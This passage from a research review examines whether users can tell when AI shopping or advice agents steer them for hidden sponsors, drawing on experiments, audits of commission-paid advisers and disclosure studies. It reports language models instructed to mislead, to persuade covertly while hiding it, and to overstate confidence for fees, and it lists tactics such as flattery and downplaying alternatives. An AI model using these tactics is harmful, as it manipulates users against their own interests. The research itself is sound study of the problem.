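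Diaconescu and colleagues compared several models of how players learned. The simplest, the Rescorla-Wagner rule, has a fixed learning rate, so it can't speed up when an adviser seems to be switching sides. At a rate of 0.2, someone who thinks the advice is right 90% of the time drops to 72% after one misleading card and to 58% after two. The best-fitting model has three levels: whether the current advice is right, how inclined the adviser is to give right advice, and how quickly that inclination is changing. Its learning rate rises when the adviser seems changeable. Players also followed their own beliefs less consistently at such times.

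Diaconescu and colleagues report that players were right in 73% of rounds. Betting on the more likely colour in the chart would have been right 65% of the time on average, so the advice clearly helped. But the advice itself was right 74% of the time, so on average the players did no better than if they had followed every card. (An adviser facing such a trusting player might have misled him more often.)

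In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his cards from six decks, each right either 80% or 20% of the time. The player could see which deck each card came from. A player who learned which decks were bad and bet against them could have been right 80% of the time, but players managed only 64%, about as good as using the chart alone. They also gave the cards less weight than in the main game. People may therefore learn more readily from an adviser with intentions than from a source without any, even when the source is easier to work out.

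Nine of the 16 advisers switched between helping and misleading as their incentives changed. Four helped throughout, and their advice was right 85% of the time. The other three gave nearly useless advice from the start, right 56% of the time, and they were the only ones to earn the larger bonus. Their players correctly learned to ignore them, but this didn't hurt the advisers, who only needed the players to score badly. A shopping agent, however, earns no commission from a user who ignores it, so it has more reason to copy the advisers who helped first and misled later.

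### Judging advisers without seeing outcomes

Players in that game saw the result of every bet. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) discusses two earlier studies in which participants could tell good advisers from bad ones without this feedback. In one, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, participants dated historical events, and advisers gave a best guess and a range. Participants could have noticed that an adviser's range was very wide or that a guess was absurd, such as 1450 for the US constitution. A close guess could also have matched something they half remembered.

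The other study, by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), found that people trusted advisers who confidently agreed with them. Agreement works as a substitute for feedback when the judge is usually right, because a good adviser will then agree with the judge more often than a bad one. The table shows how often a judge would agree with different advisers on two-option questions if the judge's errors were independent of the adviser's.

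| Judge is right | Agrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Agrees with one who is right 60% of the time | Agrees with a flatterer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of the time | 66% | 54% | 100% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% of the time | 42% | 48% | 100% |

Agreement is a weak signal even in the first row. A judge would need about 100 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the better adviser, compared with 13 if someone revealed the right answers. In the second row agreement is unrelated to accuracy, and in the third it favours the worse adviser. The flatterer, who repeats the judge's opinion, has the highest agreement in every row.

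People tend to ask for advice when they don't know the answer, which is when an adviser's agreement with them is least useful for judging whether to trust it. A shopping agent could also agree with users about products they know well and steer their choices of products they know nothing about. An adviser's confidence can be just as misleading if a fee depends on it. In the *Confidence Game* experiment, a language model told to maximize its fees claimed high confidence on more than half of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

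### AI assistants that were always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues then tested whether people could learn about an AI assistant that could argue its case. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard, and people got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

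The instructions told the assistant to argue for an assigned answer, true or false, and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the main measure was how many participants switched to the assistant's answer. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, where some participants had a human adviser instead.

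| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Adviser had always been right | Half right | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

(The figures are the share of participants who switched in the fifth conversation. For experiment 3, they cover only participants who had conversations.)

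In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about, so switching answers was easy. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference. With feedback, people learned from the record, though not enough. After seeing the assistant fail four times in a row, 61% still chose its answer. With only two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the opposite answer.

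In Experiment 3, the researchers repeated the comparison with 420 students, randomly assigning them to get feedback or not. This time the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% and 21% are therefore the shares of people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Without feedback, the assistant misled 38% of people after a perfect record and 48% after a record of constant errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

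Feedback protected people from an assistant with a bad record, but it seems to have made them easier to mislead when the assistant's record was good. An assistant that had been right four times misled 67% of people who knew about its record and 38% of those who didn't. The disloyal adviser in Sobel's model of credibility exploits this kind of trust.

Participants without feedback could still tell true claims from false ones to some extent. During the first four conversations in experiment 3, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But people who had resisted its false claims were no more suspicious of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

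That resistance also depends on already knowing the subject. Across all four experiments, true claims had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones when participants were 90% confident in their first answer, but only about one point when they were 50% confident. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

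### Mistaken or working for someone else?

People who got feedback could see that a bad assistant was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. In a survey after experiment 1, participants rated the likelihood of two explanations for the always-wrong assistant's answers on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.7 for the explanation that it had made errors and 5.9 for the true explanation, that someone had told it to mislead them.

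Telling honest mistakes from steering matters because a better model would fix only the mistakes. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment saw only right and wrong answers to unrelated questions, so they could not check whether the errors favoured a sponsor's brand. A shopper might do better by noticing which products an agent's mistakes favour, but the experiment did not test this.

People didn't always act on a correct judgement of the assistant. In experiment 1, participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but most still followed it on the last question. The assistant's conversational skill may be part of the reason. In experiment 3, a bare message stating the answer persuaded 17% of people overall, compared with 42% for a conversation. Of the tactics the researchers coded, flattery was most strongly linked with success, including when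 it appeared in the assistant's first message. They didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success.

### Human advisers and high starting trust

The 263 people in experiment 4 got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them received feedback. They ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start.

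This doesn't show that people trust an adviser more because it is an AI. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human. Almost everyone who had the AI recognized it, but those who had a human guessed no better than chance, and their guess made no clear difference to how often they were persuaded. The quality of the arguments probably mattered more. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants, and in nearly half of the conversations they had to argue against the answer they had first given. A doctor or an experienced salesperson might have done much better.

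A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. When the AI had been right four times, 90% of people switched to its answer, compared with 55% when it had been right only twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Being right may have added less to the humans' credibility because they often explained even right answers badly.

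Trust in the AI was high before it had any record. In the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four right answers, the AI's figure rose only to 90%, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. This comparison slightly understates the effect of experience, because the AI argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the last. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers hadn't planned, a perfect record raised the figure from 74% to 90%. Even so, most of the trust was there at the start, and a user who begins by trusting every new agent gives a steering agent an early opportunity.

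High starting trust may be specific to factual questions. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 102 Colombian students whom they would consult in 30 imaginary situations. The students leaned towards AI for facts and towards people for social matters. Choosing a washing machine is closer to a factual question, while deciding whether to take out a loan with a partner may be both factual and social.

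Jones and colleagues' results come from five short conversations in one sitting, with no payment for right answers. People with money at stake might pay closer attention. The first three experiments used students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, but all its conditions included feedback. The evidence that people can't learn without feedback therefore comes entirely from students.

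The always-wrong assistant is also far easier to detect than a realistic steering agent. An ideal learner needs about 20 outcomes to identify an agent that gives good advice 70% of the time, and these participants saw four. If people only partly adjust to an adviser that is always wrong, they will probably adjust even less to one that is usually right.

### Choosing and combining several AI advisers

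Asking several AIs at once can give users information that one AI's track record doesn't provide. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Some participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend, and others whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of the cases, and a language model wrote its explanations. Before participants saw any advice, about 64% of their predictions were correct.

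Three AIs were better than one in two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% for dating. The difference for reoffending wasn't statistically significant, and five AIs weren't detectably better than one in any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five. Their errors probably overlapped, since all the models in a task had learned from the same 500 cases.

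Participants responded strongly to unanimity. The table shows what they did when they first disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to a unanimous panel | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to a 2–1 majority | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a right answer when a unanimous panel was wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right answer when a 2–1 majority was wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |

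Giving unanimity this much influence is reasonable if the advisers are independent. Three independent AIs that are each right 70% of the time will be right 93% of the time when all three agree, and a 2–1 majority will be right 70% of the time. But users who react this way are easy to mislead if all three agents share a sponsor or a product feed. Tsuchiya and Baba also point out that someone could copy an AI many times to create an artificial majority.

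A single dissenter made people less likely to adopt the panel's majority answer. In the reoffending task, when people disagreed with the majority of a five-member panel, they switched to its answer in 67% of cases if the panel was unanimous, but in only 38% if it split 4–1. One independently funded agent might therefore help a user resist four agents that share a sponsor. But a sponsor could also use one paid agent to cast doubt on four honest ones. When people started with the wrong answer in this task, they switched to the correct one in 68% of cases if the panel unanimously supported it and in 35% if a 4–1 majority did. With a 3–2 split, the advice didn't detectably improve accuracy, and people's confidence fell in two of the three tasks.

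Some participants wrote that they felt pressure to go along with the majority, while others treated the AIs' advice as a vote. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational style had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how much people relied on them. The experiment shows how people combine advice, but not how they learn whom to trust, because participants no longer saw the right answers after three practice questions and all the AIs were equally accurate.

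*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* did ask people to choose among advisers. Its 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each one, and participants chose the one they would want to ask:

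- 40% of choices went to the adviser that appealed to the participant's values but recommended the option those values seemed to count against.
- 31% went to the adviser that matched the participant's values in both its reasons and its recommendation.
- 29% went to the adviser that recommended the option the participant's values favoured, but for other reasons.

People may like an adviser that challenges them by appealing to what they care about. That preference is risky when the adviser's incentives are hidden, because a language model can find appealing reasons for almost any recommendation. A bank's agent could learn that a customer cares most about family and present a loan as a way to look after the family. However, the experiment had no sponsors, and it used the questionnaire to infer which option people favoured instead of asking them.

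The preference for the challenging adviser disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing their replies first. Participants were also more cautious when the AI would have more control. They chose no adviser in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The dilemmas had no right answers and participants saw no outcomes, so their choices reflect first impressions rather than a track record.

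### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can learn, over a long series of decisions, which of several AI agents serve their interests when a different party secretly pays for each agent. Diaconescu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on hidden motives, but each player had one human adviser and knew that the adviser's incentives might conflict with the player's own. Users of AI agents may not know to look for a hidden motive. They may also have to learn about several agents at once from outcomes they only sometimes see, while updates change how the agents behave.

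A basic version would fit into a laboratory session. At the rates of good advice assumed earlier, an ideal learner would need about 130 outcomes to recognize five loyal agents, fewer than the 192 rounds in Diaconescu and colleagues' game. If participants saw only one outcome in four, as shoppers might, the experiment would probably take several days. Researchers could compare participants who know who pays each agent with those who don't, and check whether either group can tell steering from honest error.

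The nearest existing study, Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), used human advisers. The advisers gave clients information about the value of jars of coins, and each had an incentive to make clients think that one particular jar was worth more. When clients could choose advisers by reputation, the advice showed little self-serving bias, as long as nobody disclosed the conflict of interest. Clients' ability to choose seems to have kept the advisers fairly honest, so the clients had little steering to detect. The value of a jar of coins is also much easier to establish than whether a five-year warranty was worth buying.

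## Human advisers paid by commission, and what disclosure does

Commissions influenced the advice people gave long before shopping agents existed, so customers have had decades to learn which advisers to avoid. Economists check the quality of this advice with audits, in which trained people pose as customers, follow a script and record what each adviser recommends.

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent auditors posing as clients to American financial advisers. Some auditors presented a portfolio built on a mistake that pays advisers well, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others presented one that pays advisers little, such as index funds with very low fees. The advisers encouraged the return-chasing. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.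 Advisers who were merely incompetent should sometimes have erred towards lower fees, so the pattern suggests that incentives played a part.

An audit needs a standard of good advice, and economists don't always agree on one. A European Commission audit of financial advisers in 27 countries rated almost 60% of the advice unsuitable, but it counted recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, which standard investment theory doesn't support. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) discussed this problem in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* and chose to study life insurance in India, where good advice is easier to define.

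Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies during the policy. Whole life and endowment policies are also savings plans that pay out at the end. In one example, a 35-year-old man pays the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years for an endowment policy with 500,000 rupees of initial cover. A term policy with that much cover costs 2,767 rupees a year. If he bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8% interest, his family would have better cover throughout, and after 25 years he would have 50% more money than with the endowment policy.

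An agent would earn much less from selling the term policy. One bank capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for savings-type policies and 25% for term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees on the savings-type policy in the example and about 690 rupees on the term policy.

In Anagol and colleagues' study, one agent responded to the idea of term insurance with "Are you planning on killing yourself?" In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent recommended a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the auditors add that they wanted cover for risk and preferred to save in a bank, but agents still recommended term insurance in only 9% of the pilot visits that followed.

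In the main experiment, the researchers randomly varied what auditors said they needed and which kind of policy they said they had heard was good. When the auditor needed term insurance, 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone and 74% recommended whole life alone. An auditor's need for term insurance made agents 12 percentage points more likely to include a term policy in their recommendation, and an auditor's saying they had heard it was good made agents 10 points more likely to do so. Agents went along with mistaken beliefs even when correcting them would have earned a higher commission. A customer who arrives with a wrong idea will therefore often hear an expert confirm it, and may take this as a sign that the expert is good.

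Some of the agents may have believed their own advice. The official study guide for prospective agents taught that customers had no other way to replicate whole life insurance. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) added a survey of agents in the published version and attributed the poor advice to both commissions and limited product knowledge. Changing how agents are paid wouldn't correct what they had learned from the study guide.

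The audits don't measure learning directly, because the auditors weren't real customers and no auditor saw the same agent twice. But sales give some indication of it. Endowment and similar policies made up more than 80% of Indian life insurance sales in 2000, and the Life Insurance Corporation still listed an endowment policy as its most popular plan in 2012. The man in the example would pay about 403,000 rupees in premiums and get back at least 625,000 after 25 years. He would probably be satisfied, and the payout wouldn't show him that he could have done better.

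### Public records of misconduct

Before hiring a financial adviser, American clients can look up the adviser's customer disputes and disciplinary events in BrokerCheck, a public database. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used it to study about 1.2 million people who had registered as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015.

"The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" reports that 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. By rough arithmetic, they would account for 36% of new misconduct (5 × 7.28%). A client could therefore avoid a good deal of risk by looking up an adviser's record in a database.

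About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year, usually at firms that employed more past offenders. More than one adviser in seven had a misconduct record at some large firms, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. If clients consistently avoided advisers with records, firms would have little reason to hire them.

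Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary retail investors and in counties with older or less educated populations. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in clients who don't know that misconduct records exist or can't interpret them, while others use a clean reputation to attract better-informed clients. They don't consider the evidence conclusive. The database can't show which clients looked up their advisers, but it does show that a public track record hasn't been enough to drive repeat offenders out of business. In *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (2024), the same economists still put the share of advisers with a history of serious misconduct at about one in fifteen.

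These records also omit most of the conduct relevant to this report. An adviser can recommend an expensive fund to every client without breaking a rule, and the database won't record it.

### A disclosure rule that agents could avoid

The usual remedy is *disclosure*, which means telling the customer about the commission or other conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it.

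On 1 July 2010, while Anagol and colleagues were running their audits, India began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, a kind of whole life insurance that puts the customer's savings into shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges on these policies, so the new rule made it possible to test what happens when customers learn more about the agent's incentive but nothing more about the price.

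Agents recommended unit-linked policies in 80% to 90% of visits before the disclosure rule and in 40% to 65% afterwards. But they were no more likely to recommend term insurance. They switched mainly to ordinary whole life policies, which also paid high commissions and had no disclosure requirement.

The auditors happened to visit more agents of state-owned insurers after the change, and adjusting for this and other differences reduced the estimated drop from 25 to 19 percentage points. The drop was clear among agents of state-owned insurers but not among those of private ones. Auditors who asked about commissions got much the same recommendations as those who didn't, both before and after the rule.

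An operator of AI agents could make a similar switch. If it had to disclose commissions from outside sellers but not the margin on its own products, it could steer users towards those products.

### How disclosure can make advice worse

Even if a rule covered every product, its effect would depend on how advisers and clients responded to disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), disclosure led advisers to bias their advice more, and clients generally discounted biased advice too little.

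An invented example shows how these two effects combine. The best amount for a customer to spend is $800, and the adviser earns more when the customer spends more.

| | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser recommends | $900 | $1,000 |
| Customer subtracts | $20 | $70 |
| Customer spends | $880 | $930 |
| Overspending | $80 | $130 |

The customer is now more sceptical but still loses another $50. Disclosure would help this customer only if it increased the customer's discount by more than it increased the adviser's exaggeration. The right discount after disclosure is $200, but the customer can't work that out just from learning that the adviser earns a commission.

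Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. The first is strategic. Advisers who expect clients to discount their advice exaggerate more to compensate, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, except that real clients may not anticipate the full exaggeration. The second is *moral licensing*. Once advisers have warned a client, exaggerating feels less wrong to them because the client can no longer complain of not knowing. The same researchers examined both mechanisms in two further studies for *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

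An AI agent can exaggerate strategically without having feelings. If users discount recommendations that carry a disclosure, a company that trains its agent to increase sales will tend to produce one that makes stronger recommendations. Moral licensing may not apply to a language model at all, but it could apply to the people who write the model's instructions, if they feel they have done their duty by putting a notice on the screen.

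Competition for clients may not prevent the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, reputation kept advisers fairly honest only when nobody disclosed the conflict of interest.

### Why clients follow advice they distrust

Disclosure can also reduce people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure on them to follow it, as Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report from six experiments in *The Burden of Disclosure*.

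Suppose a customer thinks a bank's loan is $10 worse than the alternative and is about to decline it. The adviser then mentions a bonus for every loan sold. This makes the customer suspicious, and the loan now seems $30 worse. But declining it would now also mean refusing to help the adviser, which to this customer feels as bad as losing $40. So the customer takes the loan. The disclosure has reduced the customer's trust in the adviser but increased their reliance on the advice, and a survey that measured only trust would make the disclosure look successful.

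Disclosure can also make customers worry about offending the adviser. Once they know about the adviser's bonus, declining a loan can look like an accusation that the adviser put the bonus first, when before it might only have meant that they didn't want the loan. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) call this worry *insinuation anxiety*. They found it in three experiments with imagined medical situations and in a field experiment where both parties had money at stake. Clients can feel it without caring about the adviser's income, and it also occurred when the conflict of interest wasn't financial.

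Disclosure sometimes raises trust. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018), readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and found the blogger more persuasive. They may have assumed that companies are more likely to pay someone who knows the subject. The effect was smaller when readers thought carefully about the disclosure, which people skimming an answer on a phone may not do.

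The social pressures are probably weaker when the adviser is a program. Few people will take out a loan because they are worried about offending a banking app, and nobody is waiting for their answer. But these experiments used human advisers, so they don't show how people respond to an agent they talk to every day. The effect on perceived expertise doesn't depend on politeness, so it could apply more easily to programs.

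### When disclosure helps

Sah and colleagues also found ways to reduce the pressure to comply:

- An outside source makes the disclosure instead of the adviser.
- The adviser doesn't know that the client knows about the conflict.
- The client can change the decision later.
- The client decides in private.

These conditions let the client use the information without having to refuse the adviser to their face. They do less to prevent exaggeration, since an adviser who expects clients to hear about the conflict from someone else can still exaggerate to compensate.

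The content of a disclosure also matters. Anagol and colleagues summarise several studies with mixed results. Bertrand and Morse found that people took out fewer expensive payday loans after seeing how the fees would add up over time. Clear summaries of fund fees slightly improved the choices of Harvard staff and business students. But in a high-stakes insurance experiment, De Meza and colleagues found that disclosure didn't change what buyers did. Buyers can see what a choice will cost from a total in dollars, but when an adviser says "I earn a commission", they have to work out how the commission has affected the advice.

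A second opinion can help a client judge how far to discount the first. Clients often don't get one, partly because it takes time and money and partly because they don't want to insult their adviser. American dental patients in a study cited by Anagol and colleagues recognised the value of a second opinion but were reluctant to seek one if they already had a relationship with their dentist. Asking a second AI agent takes little time or money and offends nobody, but the second agent may have the same sponsor as the first.

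Just mentioning another adviser can improve the advice a little. Some of the Indian auditors said they had heard about a policy from another insurance agent, and others said from a friend. Overall, this made no clear difference. But when auditors needed term insurance and believed that whole life was better, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if the auditor had mentioned another agent. Agents were also about 10 points more likely to include it for auditors who showed some knowledge of insurance, though this result was less certain. In both cases the agents mostly added a term policy to a whole life policy, so these customers would usually still have bought a product they didn't need.

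Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had conflicting results. Some suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. But Cain and Banker argue that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying, so clients know exactly what to do with the disclosure. That objection applies strongly to shopping agents, which can steer people without lying, as in Zac and Gal's experiment.

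Disclosure is more likely to work when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. An adviser may turn down a commission rather than disclose it, and the client then benefits without having to interpret a disclosure. The Indian agents had a more profitable option, because they could switch to another product and keep the commission. Many employed advisers can't refuse commissions, but the operator of an AI agent usually can. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of just revealing them.

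### What silence should mean

In theory, an honest operator will disclose without a law requiring it. Economists in the early 1980s argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their products will do so voluntarily, because buyers will think the worst of those who don't, as with the retailer's missing repair records. This is called *unravelling*.

Suppose agents' commissions are 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, all equally common. Each operator can prove its rate or stay silent, and wants users to think the rate is low.

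1. If everyone stays silent, users assume the average, 10%. Operators with rates of 0% and 5% gain by disclosing.
2. Users then know that a silent operator charges at least 10%, and the average of the remaining rates is 15%. The operator with a rate of 10% now gains by disclosing.
3. Only 15% and 20% remain, with an average of 17.5%, so the operator with a rate of 15% discloses too.
4. Anyone still silent must have a rate of 20%.

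By this reasoning, users should assume that an operator that doesn't disclose its commission charges the highest rate, but the argument fails if enough users don't follow it. Suppose 60% of users assume a commission of 10% when an operator is silent, while the rest correctly work out the average commission of silent operators. Operators with rates of 15% and 20% can then both stay silent. The second group of users estimates 17.5%, which brings the average estimate over all users to 13%. This is below both actual rates, so neither operator gains by disclosing. The users who assume 10% underestimate the commission by 7.5 percentage points on average.

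*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game. Senders knew the quality of something and could report it truthfully or say nothing, and receivers then responded. Senders reported good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' responses accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. They could often expect silence to work, so they weren't withholding by mistake.

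The Indian agents seem to have made a similar calculation. They would have gained nothing by switching to products with undisclosed commissions if customers had assumed those commissions were as high as possible.

Users of AI agents lack repeated feedback. In a laboratory, the experimenter can reveal the hidden number after each round. Someone who buys a washing machine through an agent may eventually learn whether it is reliable, but will rarely learn what the agent's operator earned from the sale. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose something. That seems more promising than waiting for customers to learn from experience.

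Unravelling also requires that users can verify what companies disclose, and they can't verify most statements like Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads. That promise looks like the first step of the argument, in which the company with the least to hide speaks first, but an operator that takes commissions could make the same promise unless lying would hurt it. The model itself may have no information about its operator's contracts, in which case users can't infer anything about them from its silence or even from a sincere denial.

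How much a user should infer from silence therefore depends on how often unpaid agents say they are unpaid. Suppose half of all agents take commissions, and none of those falsely denies it. If 80% of unpaid agents state that nobody pays them, a silent agent is five times as likely to be taking commissions as not. If only 10% do, the odds are 1.1 to 1, and silence is very weak evidence of commissions. A user faced with a silent agent can learn more by asking the operator who pays when a sale goes through. An operator with nothing to hide has little reason to avoid that question, so an evasive answer is stronger evidence than the original silence.

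## Experiments on whether people notice an AI that steers them

Users will ask who pays an agent only if something makes them suspicious. To test how often people become suspicious, researchers have instructed an AI to steer them, recorded their choices, and asked what they noticed.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 American e-book readers each choose one Kindle book to receive. The catalogue held 5,495 popular titles priced from about $3 to $10. The researchers secretly made a fifth of the books each person saw "sponsored", and picked those books at random. Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

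- Search placement: an ordinary search page listed sponsored books first.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- Persuasion: the chatbot also had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: the persuasive chatbot put a "Sponsored" label on those books, and participants got a warning that it would promote some products.
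- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people subtly and hide that it was doing so.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. The effect of that instruction was about the same for all five language models tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

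Books were sponsored at random, so people would have chosen a sponsored one about 20% of the time without any steering. Users of real agents can't see this baseline. Persuasion raised the rate by 41 percentage points, so about two thirds of the people who chose a sponsored book from the persuasive chatbot did so because of the steering. When the chatbot concealed its persuasion, the share was about half.

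The label and warning lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reported standard errors imply a rough 95% interval from a drop of 12 or 13 points to a rise of one point. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, so timing could have affected the result. But even a 13-point drop would leave most of the steering in place. The chatbot sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, which is similar to how readers interpreted the blogger's disclosure.

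The models steered people mostly without lying. They praised almost every sponsored book and wrote about 67 more words on it than on the others. They also added caveats to the other books or made them sound dull. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model did more to play down the alternatives. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that playing down the alternatives caused the choice. Still, a user who watches for exaggerated praise may overlook a good book because the model gave it only one dull sentence.

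### What the detection score measures

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. Their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero.

The score therefore combines suspicion with accuracy. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were correct, which gives the average score of 17.9%. With concealed persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were correct. Most people failed because they never suspected anything, but those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was pushing.

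The 35.1% for labelled persuasion looks surprisingly low, since participants could have named the books with labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot's advice. Someone who thought the chatbot was fair because it labelled its sponsors would have reported no bias and scored zero. The score may therefore understate how many people saw the labels, but it suggests that many didn't treat them as a reason to doubt the advice.

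Some people also report bias when the descriptions are neutral. Judging from the scores, about 10% did so with chat placement. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be persuading them or only listing sponsored books first. By Bayes' rule, noticing bias should raise the chance of persuasion from 50% to 70%, but noticing nothing should lower it only to 46%. For concealed persuasion, the figures are 60% and 49%, so in both cases noticing nothing wrong is almost no evidence that an agent is loyal.

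Concealment roughly halved the detection score, but it also halved the steering, from 41 points above the baseline to 21. An operator would accept weaker steering only if it worried more about getting caught than about losing sales.

### Why people were content with steered choices

Salvi and colleagues also let participants keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five versions of the experiment. The researchers then told participants the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion versions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, but barely changed with search placement.

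Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction instead of pushing people into choices they didn't want. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were chosen at random from popular titles that matched the reader's request, so on average a steered reader got a book about as good as any other. A real sponsor might pay most to promote products that people wouldn't otherwise buy.

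The test would also miss small losses. If steering moved someone from a book worth $5 to them to one worth $3, they would still turn down the dollar. Participants also hadn't read the book yet and had nothing to compare their choice with, like the driver with an unnecessary new engine. Users' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence about whether an agent is steering them, and the experiment can't show that the steering was harmless.

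### A fund that is worse whatever happens

To measure harm, researchers need a choice with a right answer. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, created one with two invented index funds. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, and then chose between two providers tracking the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units per purchase and 3%. What the investor gets back is proportional to:

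(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

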